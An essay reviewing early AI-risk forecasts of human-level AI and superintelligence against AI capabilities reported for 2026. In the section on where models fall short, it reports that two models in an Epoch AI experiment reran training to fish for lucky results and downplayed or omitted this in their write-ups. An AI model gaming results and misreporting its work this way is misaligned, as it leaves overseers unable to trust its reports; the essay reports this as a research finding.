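# How the early AI risk community's forecasts of human-level AI look in 2026

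## Who made the early forecasts and what kinds of date they gave

Human-level artificial intelligence means a machine that can do roughly the range of mental work people do. Researchers have been predicting its arrival almost since the first computers. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted it within twenty years, and the statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI timelines*. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 95 such dated predictions going back to the 1950s. In these predictions, both experts and non-experts most often expected AI 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing.

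Between 1993 and 2013, a small group of writers, philosophers and programmers seriously considered when human-level AI might arrive. They thought a machine more intelligent than people might be the best thing anyone ever built, or the last thing. The dates they gave, and those given by the people they read and polled, range from 2005 to centuries from now. Several have passed, and others fall within the next decade.

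### The mailing list, the institutes and the blogs

The group first gathered on an email list. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992 to promote a libertarian-leaning philosophy of self-transformation and "boundless expansion" through technology. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) dates the launch of the extropians mailing list to 1991 and counts Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel among those who later developed its ideas in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so much of what they wrote before the late 1990s is unavailable. Forecasts made only on the list in 1993, for example, can't be graded, and the surviving record leans towards people who also wrote essays.

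Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, thought the email list was perhaps the most important thing the Extropy Institute did, though he admitted that the quality of such discussions varied, "putting it mildly". He remembered the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, as two of the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. Max More named Bostrom and Yudkowsky as participants in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter.

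Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer, met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on the list. The two founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, according to Wikipedia's 2005 article on the institute. The article also lists Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as members of its advisory board from 2004. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began as a project to build an AI but later focused mainly on the danger of anyone building one. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg joined him there. The Oxford institute polled people on when they expected human-level AI, and one of its researchers, Stuart Armstrong, wrote the 2012 study of past predictions with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute.

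Two blogs brought the argument to more readers. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias from 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the core of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. In late 2008 the two men debated on Overcoming Bias whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. They nicknamed such rapid self-improvement "foom". Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. A year later he was also the first to comment on Shane Legg's forecast, asking how Legg could be so confident.

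Legg shared the community's interest in the Singularity but took his evidence from machine learning and neuroscience. In 2009 he was working among neuroscientists at University College London and posting a review of his predictions at the end of each year. In 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He was also skeptical of people who argued about AGI (artificial general intelligence, the later name for human-level AI) on the internet. He wrote under the same post that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence online and kept the term out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks.

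Goertzel and others began the AGI conferences in 2008 for researchers who openly wanted general intelligence, so polls taken there sampled that group. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes a poll by Seth Baum and colleagues of 21 attendees at the 2009 meeting. In the largest poll of the period, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. Most of these respondents had no tie to the extropians or LessWrong, and their answers are evidence of what the community could have learned by asking people outside it.

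Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented his paper on the Singularity at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The extropians read it closely, and few documents did more to shape what the early AI risk community expected. Vinge was outside that community, so people don't count his range of dates among "the community's forecasts", by which they mean the dates given by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson, with Legg on the edge of the group.

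### Human-level AI, superintelligence, the Singularity and seed AI

The forecasters predicted different events, and even "human-level AI" had several meanings. Legg predicted "roughly human level AGI" without defining it further. Respondents to the 2009 conference poll estimated when an AI would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's written conversation from a person's. A machine might pass that test without being able to run a laboratory.

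Superintelligence is a much higher bar. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creative scientific work. He excluded companies and the scientific community on the grounds that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition leaves open how a superintelligence works and whether it is conscious. In *FAQ: - superintelligence* (1998), a draft he posted to the extropians that August, Bostrom said it might even run on a human brain with extra circuitry.

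Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "Singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four ways this could happen: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building pure AI. His forecast could therefore come true without human-level AI in the usual sense, so judging it only by progress in machines tests a narrower claim than the one he made.

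Yudkowsky's early writing adds the idea of a seed AI, which *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes as a program "initially dumber than human" that could redesign itself, use the gain to do so again, and continue until it passed human ability. A seed AI could exist for some time before anything at human level did. How long depends on the speed of self-improvement, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008. If self-improvement is very fast, a date for a working seed AI is nearly a date for the Singularity, and the machine passes human level on the way. If it is slow, the milestones could be decades apart, and a forecaster might be right about one and badly wrong about the next.

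Legg has since made finer distinctions himself. The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, reports a scale that runs from minimal AGI, an agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, through full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, to superintelligence. He put full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so the choice of definition can change whether a forecast falls before or after a deadline.

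### Target dates, single years, windows and distributions

The dates differ in form as well, and the form settles what would count as getting it wrong.

A target date is the date by which someone means to finish, which may be earlier than the date they think most likely. Missing it means the plan failed, but doesn't show that the planner's forecast was wrong. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan had a target of this kind. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to get ahead of nanotechnological weapons, and he wrote that this was "not the most likely date". Armstrong and Sotala treat plans as conditional predictions that the plan will work if someone carries it out. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, the New Year's Day post that announced the plan to the extropians, included such a condition, "Assuming we get started soon" (Yudkowsky 2000). The condition partly excuses a missed date, but setting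 the date still implies that he thought it was possible.

Forecasts that name a single year are the easiest to remember but the hardest to grade fairly. Suppose an engineer predicted in 2000 that the first driverless lorry would cross Europe in 2018. If it set off in January 2019, the prediction would be strictly false, but most people would still call it a good one. Because the engineer gave no margin of error, a grader can only report how many years off the prediction was, and in which direction.

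A forecaster who gives a window specifies how early or late the event can come before the forecast is wrong. If a volcanologist says that a mountain will erupt between 2010 and 2030, an eruption in 2009 refutes the forecast immediately, but the lack of an eruption refutes it only at the end of 2030. A window of three centuries is safe but nearly useless. The strength of the wording also matters. Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised" by a Singularity before 2005 or after 2030, which is much weaker than ruling it out, and he gave no probability.

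A distribution spreads probability over many years. For example, an astronomer might give a 10% chance that someone finds life on another planet by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. No single result can refute this forecast unless the astronomer gave that result no chance at all, but a grader can check how much probability the astronomer placed near the true date. A discovery in 2049 would score well and one in 2140 poorly, even though the astronomer left a 10% chance of no discovery by 2100. A grader can also partly score the forecast before any discovery. If nobody has found life by 2040, the astronomer had given that outcome about a 70% chance. Statisticians call such a case censored because the observer knows only that the date lies later.

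### Mode, median, mean and calibration

People summarise a probability distribution over years by its mode, median or mean, and confusing them can shift a forecast by several years. Suppose a forecaster gives 2025 a 30% chance and 2026, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2033, 2037 and 2045 a 10% chance each. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2025. The median, with half the probability on either side, falls between 2027 and 2028. The mean, the average weighted by probability, is 2030, because the 10% chance on 2045 makes it later. Forecasts of inventions are usually lopsided in this way, since an invention can arrive decades late but cannot arrive before the forecast is made.

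In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Legg said he had been naming 2025 as the date for human-level AI for a decade. When he tried to write down his beliefs more carefully, he found that 2025 was his mode and 2028 his mean. He attributed the later mean to the probability he gave to the 2030s, not to having become more pessimistic. His 90% interval, a range of years that he thought had a 90% chance of containing the event, ran from 2018 to 2036.

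In the surveys, "median" also means the middle answer among respondents. Each respondent names the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and the pollster reports the middle answer for each. The 2040 figure from the 2009 conference poll is the middle answer for the 50% year. It doesn't show how widely the answers varied, and the three published years together may not match any one respondent's forecast.

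Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes a hundred claims at 70%, about seventy come true, and about one in ten of their 90% intervals misses. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts. Human-level AI arrives only once, so one person's date for it can be judged by how close it was and how much probability they gave it, but that date alone is not enough to establish that the person was well calibrated.

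### The forecasts side by side

| Who | Year made | Milestone | Date or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Computers match the brain's raw processing power, with the Singularity soon after | 2021 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence | By about 2033, at a probability under 50% |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Seed AI leading to the Singularity | Target of 2010, preferably 2005 |
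| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Singularity | 2008, with a range up to 2020 |
| Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% interval 2018 to 2036 |
| Attendees of the AGI-09 conference | 2009 | AI passes a Turing test | 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Attendees of an Oxford conference on machine intelligence | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |
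| Attendees of the AGI-11 conference | 2011 | AGI | Nearly half said before 2030 |
| Legg | 2011 | "Proto-AGI" with basic, learnt vision, movement and language | Within eight years |
| Müller and Bostrom's four expert groups | 2012–13 | Human-level AI | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 |
| Hanson | 2012 | Human-level AI | Probably centuries, at the pace of the time |

Some of these forecasters later revisited their dates. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), notes for a talk to an AI conference, Vinge reported that friends kept asking whether things were on schedule, and he kept the window he had given in 1993. Legg left his numbers unchanged at the end of 2011. Yudkowsky changed his. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), a reply to a reader on the extropians list, he wrote that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". That sentence is about what he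 expected to happen, so the target-date defence does not cover it.

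## What AI can do at the end of 2026 and which milestones that settles

By December 2026, AI systems had passed a Turing test, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and begun to finish software jobs that take a skilled programmer more than a day. But they had failed to reinvent a recent method for training AI, and nobody had built a superintelligence. So some events in the early forecasts have happened and others clearly haven't. Most of the forecasters were trying to date human-level AI, which is harder to judge because people disagree about which humans a machine has to match and on how many tasks.

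### What the strongest systems can do

In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for the human 73% of the time, as Johnson reported for the university. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, then chose which was the person. A machine indistinguishable from a person would score about 50%. The researchers had told the model to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and it did much worse without that instruction. The result is good evidence that a machine can imitate a person in a short chat, but weak evidence about anything longer or more specialised.

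AI's results in mathematics are more impressive. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, over about six weeks. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, and the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the day after its release. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, a question open since 1979.

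People still chose the problems and often the approach. Another November project concerned how to define the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points. The physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That means an even chance of finishing a job that would take a person more than three working days, however long the model itself runs. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and it has been doubling about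 every 3.6 months.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

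ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles situations it has never encountered. The system plays simple puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in one setup and 70.3% in another (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

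The difference between those two scores comes mostly from memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it has saved. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an older model. Human players remember their earlier reasoning, so the adapter score is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads in that setup with 81.2%.

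ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the games' levels.

Related models can also control robots. Google DeepMind trained its 2023 model RT-2 on text and images from the web and on recordings of robots at work. RT-2 could turn a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm.

### Where they still fall short

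One clear weakness of AI is inventing new methods in AI research. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could rediscover a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which used two models that had never seen the technique, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method that beat a strong existing baseline.

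Fable 5's method didn't help. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and counted only the gain that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%.

The models also misreported their work. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A human researcher would have had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of giving the work to the models.

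Epoch AI then tested newer models. Their training data probably included the human paper, so the test no longer measured invention, but the models still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human technique. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several experiments had poor results.

METR found a similar weakness in tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

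Part of the explanation is how companies train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training process rewards the good ones. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It works less well for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Epoch AI's test had a numerical score to aim at. The difficulty of getting feedback may also matter. A program can reject a faulty line of a Lean proof with almost no computing, while each training experiment takes hours of computing and gives a noisy result.

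Models may also remain weak at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it. Several stronger models have come out since, so this result may be out of date.

### Milestones met, disputed and not met

The forecasts in the previous section name about half a dozen different events. On the evidence above, they sort as follows.

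| Milestone | Who forecast it | Position in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a Turing test | Attendees of the AGI-09 conference | Met, in short conversations | San Diego test of 2025 |
| "Proto-AGI" with basic, learnt vision, movement and language | Legg, 2011 | Met | Models that converse, interpret images and steer robots |
| Human-level AI or AGI | Legg, 2009; the polls of 2011 to 2013; Hanson | Disputed | Depends on the people and tasks compared |
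| Seed AI that improves itself past human level | Yudkowsky, 2000 | Not met | People still run the research |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, 1998 | Not met | Models remain worse than people at some intellectual work |
| The Singularity | Vinge; Yudkowsky | Not met | Nobody has created a general intelligence greater than human |

"Met" in this table means only that the event has happened. An event can happen years after the forecast date.

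Superintelligence is the easiest of these to rule out, because Bostrom's definition requires a system to greatly outperform people in practically every field. The best systems may be approaching that level in parts of mathematics, but they haven't yet caught up with people in machine-learning research or in assessing arguments.

Whether AI has reached the seed AI milestone is harder to judge than it was a year ago, because AI now does a large share of the work of improving AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic and found that AI capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the speedup (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

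Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But that is a prediction about 2027. Yudkowsky's seed AI would do the redesigning itself, while in 2026 a company's staff still do that work, using AI tools that make them much faster. That difference could disappear quickly.

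### The argument that human-level AI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that it does.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that starts from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". On this view, there is no sharp threshold. People clearly have general intelligence, a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, and a new case can be placed without an exact boundary.

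Next they argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like brain or better-than-human performance, because no individual person has all of these. A physicist who can't read music is still generally intelligent. This is a persuasive answer to anyone who says a model can't be intelligent because it makes mistakes. It also changes the comparison from everything humans can do to what one human can do.

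We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way. They propose three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, enough for a Turing test. The middle is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an academic olympiad and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They found that the best models had reached the first two levels, which is more than we ask of most people before calling them intelligent. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

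In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject the definition and the rule about evidence. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A benchmark, by contrast, isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and companies can train their models to do well on it.

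They also argue that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models usually gave a confident rating. Agreement on easier cases was therefore a poor guide to how the models would handle these.

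The philosopher Tim Maudlin took this further in commenting at Daily Nous on the *Nature* essay. In principle, a large enough table of prepared answers could handle any typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin thinks that knowing how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, so asking for it isn't a bias.

This is a good objection to the claim that models are intelligent. It matters less for grading forecasts, since people like Legg and the conference attendees were predicting what machines would be able to do. A machine that could do every job in a laboratory would fulfil those predictions however it worked internally.

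A more serious problem for Chen and colleagues is that AI abilities don't go together in the way human abilities do. If someone wins a gold medal in mathematics, you can safely assume that they can also learn a board game, plan a week's work and tell when they are guessing. But GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in graph theory, when it was still scoring badly on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. We can therefore learn much less from an exam about a model than about a person, so the "same evidence for both" rule gives the machine too much credit.

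Another commenter at Daily Nous, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues also use their definition inconsistently. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics point out that some human tasks need a body, they call that demand human-centred. They give the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

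Some of the reply to them has also aged badly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical results by saying that some of the problems it had solved were more obscure than deep. That description doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis. They also wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a six-week proof or a 27-hour time horizon.

Their point about dependence on people has held up better. Epoch AI found that someone still has to set the problem and check the result. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (September 2026) called the new model impressive but expected it to do best where a computer can verify the answers. METR's November results fit that expectation.

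### "Most people", "experts" and "every task"

Much of the disagreement comes from a few words in the definitions. Suppose that, on a list of a hundred mental tasks ranging from filling in a tax return to planning an experiment, the best AI system beats a typical adult on ninety and a specialist in the relevant field on sixty. The same system is then better than most people at most tasks and better than experts at a majority of tasks, but it doesn't match people at every task.

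Early in 2026, Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, compared four prominent definitions and found that AI met none of them.

- A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, with Legg among its authors, sets the bar for "competent AGI" at the median skilled adult, across a wide range of non-physical tasks.
- Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and more than twenty others list ten mental capabilities and measure AI against people on each. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, near human level in mathematics and reading but far below it in memory and vision.
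- Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, requires a system to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- OpenAI requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Todd's choice to compare AI with skilled people makes a large difference. A model that writes better legal letters than a randomly chosen adult may still write worse ones than a lawyer, and lawyers are the people usually hired to write them. However, comparing AI only with specialists sets a standard that no human meets, because it requires one machine to be good at hundreds of professions.

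Some of the gaps on Todd's list have closed since he wrote it. He noted that frontier models couldn't beat children at Pokémon, and by July GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed. He also said they were worse than almost everyone at managing any task that takes more than a couple of days. That is no longer true of software projects with checkable results, though it may still be true of his example, getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He listed learning from weeks of experience and knowing how confident to be as weaknesses, and there is less evidence that models have overcome these.

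Whether AI meets the economic definition is no easier to settle. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, but EconoTimes (2026) noted that the company gave no score for it on GDPval, a test based on real professional work. Performance on puzzle games is poor evidence of whether an employer would prefer the model to a person.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a demanding definition, because a system fails it if people learn even one skill more efficiently. ARC Prize plans to release a harder test in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

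Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, also requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few humans could pass this test. Legg's minimal AGI requires much less, but Legg thinks that it, too, is still to come.

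The evidence suggests that AI hasn't quite reached human level, if "human level" means being able to do nearly all of the mental work that an ordinary competent person can learn to do. Some of the remaining gaps are in things that people find easy. But there is a good case that AI has reached human level if the term only requires better-than-typical performance on most mental tasks. A forecast centred on the mid-2020s looks almost exactly right under this looser definition, but remains unresolved under the stricter one.

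### Bets and questions with written criteria

One way to avoid this argument is to write down in advance what would count as passing. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their test is much harder than the San Diego one. Each of three judges interviews one machine and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges have to rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

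The 2025 result doesn't settle the bet. In two hours, a judge can teach the candidate something, return to it later and look for inconsistencies, which is hard to do in five minutes. Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win.

The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI, and both require a single system to pass several tests. For the easier one, on "weakly general" AI, the system must do well on a Turing test, a set of language puzzles and a school mathematics exam, and learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge. For the harder one, it must pass a two-hour Turing test, answer written questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

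Criteria like these are easier to check than "human-level AI", but they can end up measuring something other than what people cared about when they wrote them. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not count as weakly general because nobody had tested it on an old video game. The model car requirement is a problem for anyone interested only in mental work, because a system could excel at that work and still fail if its robot hands were clumsy.

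At the end of 2024, Marcus made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the tasks.

That was before the mathematical results of November. One of the ten tasks is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The huge Lean proofs suggest that AI can already do this or is close to it, depending on how strictly one reads "arbitrary". Other tasks will be harder to agree on, such as writing a book good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, because someone will have to judge the book's quality.

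## Yudkowsky's dates for the Singularity, 1996 to 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave about half a dozen dates for the Singularity before he turned 22. Some were predictions, and others were targets for a project he wanted to run. All the dates he put in writing had passed by December 2026 without anyone creating a smarter-than-human intelligence. His predictions got worse as he revised them. An early calculation put the Singularity in the first half of the 2020s, but by January 2001 he expected it in 2008.

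### The doubling argument and 2021

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced a new essay called "Staring into the Singularity" to the extropians on 18 November 1996. He summed up its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" and kept revising it until May 2001, the date of the last version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky 2001). Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied onto her blog the essay's opening argument, which mentions the year 2021. Because she copied it after the last revision, that year may come from a revised version rather than the 1996 original.

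The argument starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Researchers produce each doubling, so what it really takes is two years of researchers' work. Now suppose that AIs as capable as people take over the research. They run on the computers they are improving, so once the computers are twice as fast, the AIs think twice as fast and do two years' work in one. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The total time is

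2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

however many doublings there are. On paper, computing speed becomes infinite four years after AI reaches human level. Real machines would run into physical limits first, but they might be far beyond human intelligence by then.

This sum only starts once human-level AI exists, so Yudkowsky got the date 2021 from a separate, simpler calculation. He took the speed of computers at the time, assumed it would keep doubling at the same rate, and found the year it would match an estimate of the human brain's raw processing power. Together, the two calculations put human-equivalent AI in 2021 and the Singularity in about 2025. He added that he would "like to do it sooner".

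Papworth was reminded of a joke that extrapolated from the growth in Elvis impersonators, from 170 in 1957 to 85,000 by the time of the joke, to predict that they would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. Computing has kept to its trend much better. By 2021 the fastest supercomputers could do more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which was Yudkowsky's estimate for the brain at one stage, so 2021 was a reasonable prediction about hardware.

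The calculation assumes that someone will know how to program a mind as soon as the hardware is fast enough, but in 2021 nobody did. The date also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does ten times as much computing as estimated, the date is 3.3 doublings later, or nearly seven years at two years per doubling.

The four-year sum has a different weakness, which is that it treats thinking as the only thing that slows down research. People also have to build chip factories and wait for experiments to finish, and a faster mind doesn't speed those up by the same factor. METR's finding that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic by October 2026 is some evidence that AI can accelerate its own development, but much weaker evidence that each step will take half as long as the one before.

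### The race with nanotechnology

By 1999 Yudkowsky had reason to hurry because he feared molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom. The machines might copy themselves until they had consumed everything on Earth, a disaster known as "grey goo", or armies might use them as weapons. In January 1999 he called nanotechnology a "wild card" that might turn up at any time or not at all.

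Two months later, in a post that survives in another subscriber's reply of 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to pass beyond human level. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and gave 2003 as the earliest date for it. His most optimistic date for his own AI project, Elisson, was 2006. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less".

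A sentence now circulating under his name gives molecular nanotechnology a better than 70% chance of arriving between 2003 and 2015. It looks like a garbled version of this post. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the post accurately but summarises it as a forecast of a 70% or greater chance of human extinction from nanotechnology. The 70% is the remainder after the 30% chance of survival, so it covers every way humanity might fail to survive, although nanotechnology was clearly the danger he had most in mind. He never attached a probability to the years 2003 to 2015. He gave 2003 as the earliest date he could imagine for the war, and 2015 as the date by which he thought it would probably have happened.

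Yudkowsky did estimate when nanotechnology itself would arrive, in an appendix to "The Plan to Singularity" in 2000. He put a 95% chance on 2002 to 2020 and a 65% chance on 2007 to 2015, with 2012 as the median. He then moved the median to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investment. The years 2003 to 2015 contain the narrower range and lie inside the wider one, so his chance for them must have been between 65% and 95%. The circulating sentence is therefore a fair guess at what he believed, though he doesn't seem to have written it.

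The forecast was wrong, since nobody had built molecular nanotechnology of this kind by 2020, or by the end of 2026. A single miss wouldn't prove much, but he sometimes made firmer forecasts. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes an essay from about 1999 in which Yudkowsky guessed "no later than 2010", three years earlier than the date he attributed to Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the idea famous.

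In making that guess, he set aside a graph he remembered, in which the smallest piece of material that people could manipulate reached the size of an atom in about 2035. He did so because scientists had since moved single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, and laboratories could turn any DNA sequence into a protein. These were real achievements, but neither was close to a machine that could build other machines. The graph's date was later than his, and as of 2026 nobody has been able to refute it.

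People on the list objected at the time. The subscriber who preserved the March post, den Otter, thought Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology and underestimated superintelligence, which den Otter compared to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". Another subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, said the discussion was as far out of touch with reality as Scientology. Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, and asked why it couldn't be 10%, 70% or 95%. He said no "mysterious protective field" would save people from their own mistakes. That is a good answer to someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible, but it doesn't give the reason to prefer 70% to 10% that he needed to support his dates.

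### The target of 2010

"The Plan to Singularity", which Yudkowsky published on New Year's Day 2000, gives a predicted date and a target date for AI that are ten years apart.

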